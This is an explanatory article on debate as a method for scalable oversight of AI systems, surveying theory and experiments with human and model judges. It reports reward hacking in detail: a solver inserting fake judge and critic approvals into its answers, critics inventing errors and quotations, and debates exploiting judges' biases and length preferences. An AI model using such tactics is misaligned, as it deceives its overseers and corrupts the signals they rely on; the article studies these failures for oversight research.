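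The theoretical case comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. Let *H* be the judge, treated as a computer program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. A judge working alone can answer only questions in the class P. If one system supplies an answer with evidence, the judge only has to check the evidence, which extends its reach to the class NP. With an opponent, Alice wins a debate on question *q* if

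∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) = 1.

Alice can make an opening statement and then answer any reply Bob gives, turn after turn, until the judge sides with her. If the number of turns may also grow polynomially, debate can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes the prime-counting problem and perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves.

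The proof assumes that both debaters play perfectly, which could require unlimited computing power. It also assumes that the judge suits the problem and never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect real machine learning systems to fully achieve it.

For reward hacking, the most important assumption is that the judge can recognise a false claim once the debate has isolated it. If the judge in the prime debate wrongly believes that 91 is prime (it is 7 × 13), Alice can overstate the number of primes in any range that includes 91 by counting it as one of them. Bob can lead the judge to 91 and still lose, because the judge will agree with Alice that it is prime.

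Debaters also need evidence that they can't fake. Irving and colleagues point out that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed on heads if the coin is never revealed. With the robot hand, an opposing debater could have told the evaluators that the hand wasn't touching the object, but the evaluators would still have needed another view of the scene to check this.

### A debate about hidden images

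Language models in 2018 could not debate well, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Both debaters saw the whole image, but the judge, a small neural network, saw only the pixels they revealed. One debater argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing a pixel until the judge had seen four or six. Neither debater could falsify a pixel, but the dishonest one could choose misleading pixels.

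The researchers had trained the judge on randomly chosen pixels. The debaters were untrained and picked each pixel with a search procedure that tried 10,000 continuations and had full access to the judge.

| Pixels revealed | Judge with random pixels | Debate, any wrong digit wins for the liar | Debate, liar must name a digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

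The debate columns show how often the honest debater won, averaged over which debater moved first. Making the liar commit to a digit helped the honest debater greatly, because the liar could no longer switch digits to fit the pixels already revealed. The remaining successful lies mostly involved passing off another digit as an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect that this was because debaters could reveal only pixels with ink, so an honest debater could not show the judge a blank space where an 8 would have had a line.

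These results show that debate beat random evidence, but a single system choosing pixels alone might have done so too, so they don't show that the opponent caused the improvement. Researchers now usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single system argues for an answer unopposed. Consultancy resembles ordinary RLHF, where a policy is trained to win approval and nobody argues against it.

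### What happens when the adviser optimises harder

An extension of the image game, published in August 2026, compared consultancy with debate. The judge again saw a small part of each image, this time four of 36 square cells. In consultancy, one system named what the image showed and chose all four cells. In debate, it also named what the image showed, but then took turns choosing cells with an opponent that tried to lower the judge's confidence in that answer.

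The researchers could set how hard the systems optimised. At the lowest setting, the cells were random and the system named the class that the judge found most likely on average. At the highest, the systems played perfectly against the judge. The table shows how often the first system named the correct class. In the "altered" datasets, the researchers removed the simple statistical differences between classes.

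| Images | Random cells | Consultancy, perfect play | Four-turn debate, perfect play |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% |
| MNIST, altered | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.3% |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.6% |
| Clothing, altered | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.6% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% |
| Photographs, altered | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% |

Optimisation made the consultant less truthful on all six datasets. This process searched for rare combinations of cells that made the judge confident in a wrong class, which is a small-scale form of reward hacking. When an opponent chose half the cells, the system could seldom reach those combinations, and accuracy stayed much closer to its starting level.

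But debate was hardly better than not optimising. Even at the most favourable setting with equally strong debaters, it beat random cells by at most 2.9 percentage points. The researchers concluded that the opponent mostly limited the damage from optimisation and did little to help the judge settle harder questions, which the theory had promised it would do. Random cells are also unusually informative in this game, whereas random lines from a book would rarely answer a question about it.

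Debate's advantage disappeared when the researchers kept retraining the judge on the evidence the systems selected. On MNIST, a retrained judge that was given the digit the system had named reached 94.4% accuracy with consultancy and at most 94.1% with debate. This retraining used the true label of every image, which people overseeing a more capable system often won't have.

### Debates about a text the judge has not read

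The first large tests with people used the reading questions from QuALITY. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) had people who knew a passage write a convincing argument for the right answer and another for a wrong one. Judges who hadn't read the full passage then chose between the answers, and the arguments did not help them. The follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added a round of counter-arguments, but judges still did about as well without arguments as with them.

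Longer exchanges gave better results. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues (2023) recruited experienced competitive debaters to argue about stories that the judges couldn't read. Judges were more accurate after debates than after consultancies. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many consultancy errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, an opponent who has read the same story can show the judge that evidence.

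Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, replaced the human debaters with language models and used both people and weaker models as judges. Human judges again made fewer errors with debate, and their confidence was a better guide to whether they were right. When the researchers discarded verdicts below a confidence cutoff, the remaining verdicts were more accurate with debate at every cutoff. Optimising the debaters to be more persuasive made the judges more accurate, including judges whose preferences were not used in the optimisation. Optimisation had the opposite effect on Wen and colleagues' hurried readers, who judged a single persuasive policy.

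These comparisons depend on how often the consultant is wrong. The researchers made it argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed it would score 50%. If the consultant were right 90% of the time, the same judge would score 90%, and debate would have to beat that. The design reasonably tests whether people can resist a persuasive consultant that argues for its answer whether or not it is true, but it doesn't estimate how much debate would improve on a typical assistant.

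An opponent can also easily cancel the advantage a debater gets from hidden passages. If one debater leaves out a crucial sentence, the other can quote it, and the judge can understand it. A person overseeing a more capable system may have every relevant document and still be unable to follow the reasoning, so a quotation won't help.

### Debates in which everyone has the same information

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) tested a wider range of tasks, including some where the judge could see everything the debaters could. All the judges were language models. Debate generally beat consultancy, but the more demanding comparison is with a judge who answers without help. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) summarises the results this way: debate did not consistently beat the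 judge answering alone unless the debaters had extra information.

A judge may also need a certain level of skill before debate helps. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested model judges on code, logic and maths. Debate outperformed consultancy only for judges above a capability threshold. In one successful pair, Claude Opus 4.6 debated before Opus 4.5. The capability gap between those models is much smaller than the one many people have in mind when they discuss overseeing superhuman systems.

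The adversarial format may be part of the difficulty. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang (2026) compared standard debate with a version in which the two sides work together to resolve their disagreement. Non-expert model judges were right 49.2% of the time with standard debate and 62.1% with the cooperative version. However, cooperation weakens the protection of having an opponent who gains by exposing a lie.

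### A trial with 507 people

Carro and colleagues tested human judges without giving the debaters any private text. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well, such as mirror life and the history of supersonic aircraft. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. The judges chose between a true statement and a false one, read a single debate or consultancy, and then chose again.

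About half of the participants in each group began with a correct general belief about the subject and half with a mistaken one. This made it possible to test a worry that Irving and colleagues raised in 2018, that people might reject a true argument because it conflicts with what they already believe. Michael and colleagues had not tested this because their judges had no strong opinions about the stories.

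| Procedure | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, same question afterwards | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, related question afterwards | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The 16-point gain for individual judges on the same question was statistically significant, as were the gains from both kinds of voting. Carro and colleagues calculated the votes by regrouping judges from other parts of the experiment. Discussion among judges after a debate did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

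The result for individuals is less impressive than it looks. Judging by the percentages, there were about 92 judges, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 afterwards. With two options, a debate that left everyone guessing would have raised the average from 41.3% to 50%, which is more than half of the improvement. People guessing at random would also get at least 53 of 92 questions right about 9% of the time. The consultancy group started 10 points higher, so guessing would have raised its average less. The trial is good evidence that debate can weaken mistaken beliefs, but weaker evidence that it leads people to the truth.

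Human judges were more accurate in a slightly earlier study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025). They were right 70.1% of the time after debates on contested factual claims, including ones about COVID-19. Such claims are more familiar to the public than mirror life, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of model judges in Carro and colleagues' study. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this could have been due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. A developer who replaces human judges with a model to save money could therefore lose the benefit that debate gave people.

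### Judges who are confident and wrong

An overseer could try to make up for weak judgements by acting only on confident ones. This worked fairly well in Carro and colleagues' trial. Among the judges in this analysis, 61.3% of all verdicts after a debate were right, compared with 74.0% of verdicts given with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100.

Debate failed when it targeted known weaknesses in human reasoning. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), researchers showed 297 judges debates manipulated to exploit cognitive biases. Of the 86 judges who gave one of the two highest confidence ratings, 6 or 7, fewer than half were right. Each extra point of confidence raised the odds of choosing the side that the bias favoured by an estimated 19%, although this trend was only just statistically significant. Experience of judging debates, taking part in them or solving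 mysteries didn't reliably help, and neither did familiarity with the bias.

The experiment shows that confidence can stop being a useful warning sign once one side exploits the judge. Voting wouldn't remove a bias that most of the judges share. The researchers put the biases into the debates on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show how often trained debaters would find them.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

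Even an unbiased judge could face an argument too complicated for the opponent to refute. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano called this the problem of obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater gives a long argument with many steps, at least one of which is false. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong but can't tell which step is false, and the dishonest debater may not know either.

The prime debate avoided this problem because Bob could count the primes in any range. Suppose instead that Bob knows the correct total from a published table but can't count the primes in either half. He knows Alice is wrong, but he has to guess which half to challenge. If he picks the half she counted correctly, she can answer truthfully from then on and win. For a range of 1,024 numbers, he has to guess right ten times in a row, and he has a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing that.

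Changing the rules for the judge doesn't solve this, because the debate looks much the same to the judge whether the argument is honest or not. If Bob could win by insisting that there must be a mistake somewhere, he could defeat any long honest argument the same way. If he must identify the mistake, he will lose to a sufficiently complicated lie.

This undermines the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least for debaters with limited computing power. Michael and colleagues had mentioned the related possibility of a stalemate in which both sides' best arguments are too complex for the judge. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists a solution to obfuscated arguments as one of the things debate would need to work.

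### Prover–estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a solution in 2025. The second debater no longer has to find the false step. It only has to say how likely each step is to be true. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, describe the protocol as follows:

1. The first system, the prover, makes a claim and breaks it into smaller claims.
2. The second system, the estimator, gives a probability that each smaller claim is true.
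3. The prover picks the smaller claim whose probability it thinks is most wrong.
4. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach one that is simple enough for a person to check.
5. The result determines the rewards. The prover gains by exposing bad probabilities, and the estimator gains by giving accurate ones.

Suppose an argument has 100 steps, all of which must be true, and the estimator suspects that one is false but can't tell which. It can give each step a probability of 99%. If the prover challenges the estimate for a true step, a check shows that it was off by only one percentage point, so the prover gains very little. But if the steps are treated as independent, the chance that all 100 are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The estimator can therefore doubt the conclusion without finding the flaw.

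An honest prover could face the same problem. If all 100 steps were true but the estimator couldn't verify them, it might give the same probabilities and reject a correct conclusion. The protocol therefore requires stability: small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims must not greatly change the probability of the main one. A chain of 100 necessary steps fails this test. A conclusion that needs only three of five independent measurements to be right would pass, because it is still more than 99.99% likely when the probability of each measurement drops from 100% to 99%.

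According to the summary in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as a dishonest one if stability and some other conditions hold. One of the other conditions is that the prover knows how to answer the smaller claims correctly. Irving has explained that mathematical techniques can rewrite many problems so that they have plenty of independent evidence, which would make them stable in theory, but this doesn't help if the prover can't work out what the evidence shows.

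It is unclear how many important questions have stable arguments. A forecast based on several separate sources of data might have one. A long mathematical proof or a security argument may depend on every step, and one hidden error in either could do a lot of harm.

### An attempt to train a prover and an estimator

Guan and Hou tested the protocol on questions from QuALITY, using small Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They used stronger language models in place of the person who checks the final claim. They trained the estimator to reduce its Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the truth (counted as 1 or 0), and trained the prover with reinforcement learning.

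Neither system learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% in the main run, and its probabilities didn't reliably improve. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the estimator gave every claim a probability near 50% even though it had the passage. The prover's smaller claims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, which breaks the stability condition even when no one is trying to deceive the judge. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour barely changed from the original model's.

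Guan and Hou conclude that incentives that are good in theory may not produce good behaviour when models learn by gradual adjustment, and they argue that small scale alone doesn't explain the failure. Their experiment can't establish this, because the main run lasted up to 100 rounds and updated the prover only once every five, giving it about 20 chances to learn. They also name small models, shallow debates and noisy checks of the final claims as likely contributors to the failure. Their abstract describes agents that exploit the estimator's weaknesses, but the prover hardly changed, so it can't have learned to do this during training.

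They state that their results don't refute the protocol, and they included no arguments with deliberately hidden flaws. Irving similarly considers experiments since 2018 too underpowered to detect obfuscated arguments. He hopes to see more trials with human participants and datasets built to contain such arguments. A fair test would need debaters capable enough to construct an argument whose flaw they can't find themselves, and experimenters who still know that the conclusion is false.

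## Debate used as the training reward

Most of the debaters in the previous section were people or models not trained on the judge's verdicts. Irving and colleagues intended those verdicts to be the training reward, but a policy trained on them may learn to exploit the judge's errors. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether having an opponent prevents this.

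### The solver, the critic and the judge

The Google DeepMind team used a private collection of competition maths problems with known answers. The policy was a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed frozen throughout. The judge model solved about 67% of the validation problems when given them directly. The policy started slightly below that level and soon overtook it, so a weaker model was judging a stronger one for most of the training.

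Each debate had four steps:

1. The policy, acting as the solver, reasoned privately and then wrote out a solution with a final answer.
2. The same policy, given different instructions and acting as the critic, read the solution and wrote a short critique.
3. The judge read the problem, the solution and the critique, and decided whether the final answer was correct. It did this eight times.
4. The solver's reward *r* was the share of the eight votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was 1 − *r*. If six votes favoured the solver, it earned 0.75 and the critic earned 0.25.

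About half of each training batch trained the shared model as the solver, and the rest trained it as the critic. Both roles also lost reward for bad formatting, and the critic lost reward for exceeding a word limit.

The researchers compared debate with ordinary RLAIF, in which the same judge read the solution without a critique. They also trained one policy with a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the known answer and 0 otherwise, which gave them an approximate ceiling. In the other runs, they used the known answers only for measurement.

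### Measuring whether the judge still works

To track the judge, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which compares its verdicts with the known answers. Let TP be the number of right answers the judge accepts, FN the right answers it rejects, FP the wrong answers it accepts and TN the wrong answers it rejects. Then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

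A perfect judge scores 1. A judge whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness scores 0.

The hypothetical judge from the table in the first section shows why this is useful. It approved 75 of every 100 answers in both cases below, but its MCC differs between them.

| What changed in training | Right, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy is right more often | 67.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 17.5 | 0.60 |
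| Its wrong answers convince more often | 45 | 5 | 30 | 20 | 0.35 |

Before training, the MCC was 0.61. It hardly changes if the policy has improved but drops sharply if the policy has only become more convincing, so Kenton and colleagues treat a falling MCC as their sign of reward hacking. The MCC also falls if a critic persuades the judge to reject right answers, which matters once the critic is being trained too.

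MCC can fall without any hacking. If 95% of answers were right and the invented judge kept its original error rates, the MCC would be only 0.39, because wrong answers would be so rare. MCC could also fall if the policy stopped making obvious mistakes, leaving only errors that are hard to spot. Accuracy would normally rise in both cases, so it helps to look at MCC and accuracy together.

### Training without a critic

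With the judge alone, the reward kept rising while the MCC and the policy's accuracy on new problems fell. The solver had learned to include comments in its solutions that were written as if they came from the judge or the critic. About 90% of solutions contained such comments when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

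In one example, a boss adds nine numbered letters to a pile during the day, and a secretary types whichever letter is on top. By lunchtime the secretary has typed letter 8. The question is how many typing orders are possible after lunch. The solver assumed that letter 9 would arrive after lunch and be typed first, which gives 128 orders. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive after the secretary has worked through part of the pile. Including those cases brings the total to 704.

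The solution also contained claims that "Bob", the critic's name in the instructions, could find no flaws, that the judge found the logic clean, and that the result was an easy win. This run had no critic, and the judge accepted the answer.

Anyone reading this solution would notice the imaginary verdicts at once, even if they missed the mistake about letter 9. The exploit is therefore closer to the unreadable summaries that scored well on ROUGE than to the arguments that misled readers in Wen and colleagues' study. It worked because nobody read the solutions as part of training.

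### Training with a critic

With a critic, the MCC was stable for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak instead of collapsing. Late in training, the solver still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed, but it did not show the same hacking behaviours as one trained without a critic.

Some critiques worked as intended. On one problem, the solver had to find the smallest possible value of an expression in three positive numbers. It derived a lower limit for part of the expression and assumed that some choice of the numbers would reach it. The critic pointed out that none could, and the judge checked this and rejected the answer. On another problem, the solver was right, but the critic invented an objection to how the solver had handled zero. The judge worked through the algebra and sided with the solver.

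| Reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.63% |
| Debate | 74.74% |
| Verified answers | 77.30% |

Debate raised the peak by 2.11 percentage points. The gap between the judge alone and verified answers was 4.67 points, so debate recovered about 45% of it.

This percentage is uncertain, partly because the researchers trained on verified answers only once. If the true peak for verified answers were 75.85%, the lower end of the reported interval, debate would have recovered about 66%. The researchers put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.87%, but they warn that this estimate is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The comparison pools three runs without a critic and four with one.

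Kenton and colleagues consider the steadier accuracy more important than the higher peak. A developer who doesn't know the correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that stays near its best level is safer than one that has to be stopped at the right moment.

Some of the steadiness may reflect slower learning. To keep the two roles stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter and trained the solver on only half of each batch. Both changes should delay hacking as well as progress. Training without a critic at the same reduced rate would help separate the effects. Some evidence suggests that the critic did more than slow the solver down. When the researchers paired solvers and critics from different stages of training, both seemed to stop improving before the halfway point, yet accuracy held up afterwards.

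They also found that policies learn to exploit a judge more generally than they learn maths. When they trained on only a fifth of the problems, the policy trained on verified answers did noticeably worse on new ones, while the policy trained on the judge's verdicts lost less of its reward. This is probably because the judge has the same weaknesses on every problem, whereas mathematical techniques are more specific. A few prompts on which the judge is easy to fool could therefore affect a policy's behaviour on many others.

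### A weaker judge and a right of reply

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. It was now unlikely to solve the problems itself, so it had to rely more on the debate.

Adding a critic slowed the decline in the MCC, and letting the solver reply to the critique slowed it further. With both, accuracy under the weakened judge was almost the same as under the normal judge with a critique alone. In preliminary tests, the reply did not help with the normal judge, perhaps because that judge was already performing adequately without it.

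The debates themselves were less encouraging, as neither player learned the calm, accurate style that a human judge would find most useful. When the solver could not reply, the critic relied mainly on bluffs, inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem. When the solver could reply, it used bold type, capital letters and accusations, although the judge did pay more attention to the mathematics in these longer debates.

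### Players instructed to mislead

In another test, the solver's instructions were to give a wrong answer and make it convincing. At first it usually complied, though it sometimes revealed the instruction, as in one solution that included "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Accuracy therefore started much lower than with ordinary instructions, but training raised it to about the same peak, with or without a critic. With the normal judge, debate again kept the MCC steadier.

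The training reward probably outweighed the instruction because it depends on the judge accepting the answer, and solving the problem is an easier way to achieve that than defending a deliberate mistake.

This did not happen when the researchers told the critic to mislead a weakened judge. The critic made up arithmetic errors, the judge accepted them as real, and training did not stop the critic from doing this. The solver's accuracy still improved about as much as with an ordinary critic.

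Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test, because a policy following an instruction is easier to change than one that has learned to mislead its judges without being instructed to. They leave the second kind of policy to future work.

### Critics that exploit the judge

The critic earns reward whenever the judge rejects a solution, even a correct one. In early experiments without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured longer arguments. If the critic always wins, the solver earns nothing for right or wrong answers, so it has no reward to learn from.

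Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words stopped this. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated, but the solver's accuracy remained stable. The limits also prevent a critic from fully explaining a subtle error, so a judge may miss faults that a longer critique would reveal. Kenton and colleagues think that players trained through debate will probably exploit the judge by default unless developers restrict them.

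Instructions did not work as a substitute for these limits. The usual instructions called the critic an "Honest Broker" and told it to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training, but rarely by the end. A second set of instructions, which asked for the strongest case against the solver, produced the same behaviour. The trained critic pointed out steps that the solver had skipped, but it also quibbled over the wording of problems, which sometimes won it a few of the eight votes.

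The critic could have been more useful. In a separate experiment, the researchers froze the solver and used the known answers to train a critic. The critic learned to classify solutions to new problems as right or wrong reasonably well when it was rewarded for doing so, but it improved only slowly when it was rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. The judge may have been too inconsistent to learn from, or may have changed its verdict too rarely. Either way, a policy can recognise an error and still be unable to convince its judge of it.

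### Alternatives that did not work

Kenton and colleagues also tested two ways to reduce hacking without a critic. In the first, the judge compared two solutions and picked the better one, since a correct solution might expose the flaws in an incorrect one. The policy exploited this judge faster, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. In the second, the solver had to write short numbered steps that the judge could check individually. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly, perhaps because the format made it harder for the solver to reason.

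Neither preliminary debates that allowed a draw nor debates with a frozen critic did better than training without a critic. The researchers conclude that the critic has to train alongside the solver, but other experiments from 2026 cast some doubt on this.

### Why other experiments gave different results

Wells and colleagues trained a solver and a critic on maths problems in much the same way, with a weaker model as the judge. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to attack correct solutions with harsh, unfounded objections, and the judge increasingly accepted these objections. In one version, the critic began by agreeing with the solution and rejected it only in its final turn.

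Accuracy can rise under these conditions as long as right answers are still more likely to be accepted than wrong ones. Suppose the critic lowers the judge's acceptance rate from 90% to 30% for right answers and from 30% to 10% for wrong ones. The judge is now much worse at recognising good work, but a right answer still receives three times the average reward of a wrong one.

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference in results mainly to the task. Wells and colleagues used easier problems, which their policy could mostly solve and their judge could mostly mark correctly from the start. They limited the policy's reasoning to 768 tokens, which Kenton and colleagues think was meant to leave room for improvement. A critic also gains little from honest criticism when there are few real errors to find. The two studies agree more than this contrast suggests, since the Google DeepMind critic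 also exploited its judge until the researchers limited the length of its output.

Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, a research group, used a cheaper substitute for training. They sampled 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, and had a weaker model score the resulting debates. They could then simulate optimisation by favouring the samples that scored best. If a simulated solver draws *n* times from a pool of *N* solutions and keeps the best, the chance that it picks the solution ranked *k*-th from the bottom is

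(*k*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*k* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ.

With 10 draws from 50 solutions, the top solution has about an 18% chance of being drawn, compared with 2% for a single draw. The researchers applied the same method to the critic, favouring the critiques that lowered the solver's score the most.

On programming problems, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone lowered their accuracy. Adding a critic reversed this. Optimising the critic as well made no clear difference, so an untrained critic seemed to provide most of the benefit. The main analysis covered only 28 questions, and the team considers the result inconclusive.

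The optimisation method may explain why a frozen critic did well here and badly in the Google DeepMind study. Selecting among samples can only favour solutions that the original model produces reasonably often, and an untrained critic may cope with those. Reinforcement learning can gradually develop behaviour that the original model almost never shows, such as impersonating the judge in every solution, and a frozen critic can't adapt to it. Gould and colleagues note that their method may miss tricks that work on every question, because it optimises for each question separately.

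In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky and colleagues tested debate without optimising the debaters. Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the unaided judge at classifying answers as right or wrong, and the judge checked the critic's claims for itself. The judges in these pairings accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers after a debate than after hearing from the solver alone.

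In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less when it had a critique to read. One of these judges did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic but in only 16–31% with one. With a critic, it mostly summarised what the debaters had said.

| Study | Task | What the researchers optimised | Effect of the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
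| Kenton and colleagues | Hard maths | Solver and critic, by reinforcement learning | Less hacking, with short critiques |
| Wells and colleagues | Easier maths | Solver and critic, by reinforcement learning | Higher accuracy but a misled judge |
| Arcadia Alignment | Programming, formal proofs and visual puzzles | Solver and critic, by selecting samples | Higher accuracy, with little added by optimising the critic |
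| *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* | Programming and visual puzzles | Nothing | Better verdicts if the critic outperforms the judge |

Training could change whether a critic-judge pairing meets Elasky and colleagues' conditions. A critic that starts at the judge's level may overtake it, as the Google DeepMind policy did at solving problems. But the critic may also learn to discourage the judge from checking.

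*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak et al., 2026) shows that debaters sometimes learn better from a judge by cooperating than by opposing each other. Earlier theory assumed that the debaters already know how the judge decides. In this paper's model, they must learn this from the verdicts, without ever seeing the correct answers. For some problems, opposing debaters can't learn at all, while cooperating debaters learn after a fixed number of mistakes.

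### Human judges and tasks without known answers

No published experiment seems to have trained debaters on the verdicts of human judges. Carro and colleagues used human judges but did not train the debaters.

The time people need to judge debates is one obvious obstacle. A modest run with 100 training steps and 512 debates per step needs 51,200 verdicts. If one person judges each debate and takes five minutes, that is nearly 4,300 hours of work. A developer could replace the human judges with a reward model, but the solver and the critic could then exploit its errors.

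Human judges would have different weaknesses from model judges. People would reject a solution that impersonates them, but a confident but unfounded objection might persuade them as well as it did the models. The judge and policy in the Google DeepMind study were closely related models. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that a person overseeing a much more capable system might face different kinds of failure, though they think AI developers may well use each generation of models to judge the next.

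Even occasional human errors could cause a learner to make many more mistakes. Lechner and colleagues construct problems on which the best possible learner makes only *d* mistakes if every verdict is right. If *k* verdicts are wrong, every learner makes at least a constant multiple of *d* × *k* mistakes. In ordinary learning from labels, the extra mistakes grow roughly in proportion to *k* alone. These are worst cases, and errors may do less harm in real debates.

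A further difficulty is that calculating the MCC requires tasks with known answers. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026), a survey of models that train against or alongside themselves, found that most studies use tasks such as maths and programming, where a program can check the result.

Two related methods go somewhat further. *RLAC* (2025) trains a critic to find the requirement that a text or program is most likely to fail, but an external checker then decides whether it does fail. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) trains a writer and a critic together on creative writing and research reports. That critic suggests revisions instead of arguing before a judge. Language models provide both the training reward and the benchmark scores, so an error those models share could raise both.

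The Google DeepMind judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, whatever the reasoning. Even in maths, where the answers were known, a solver could therefore earn full reward for a right answer reached by a faulty argument, and the accuracy figures would count it as a success. The rule also made judging harder, because when a critic exposed a bad step, the judge still had to work out whether the answer was right. That could mean solving the problem itself, which debate is supposed to make unnecessary. For a safety argument or a research plan, people often need to check the reasoning, and there may be no final answer to compare it with.
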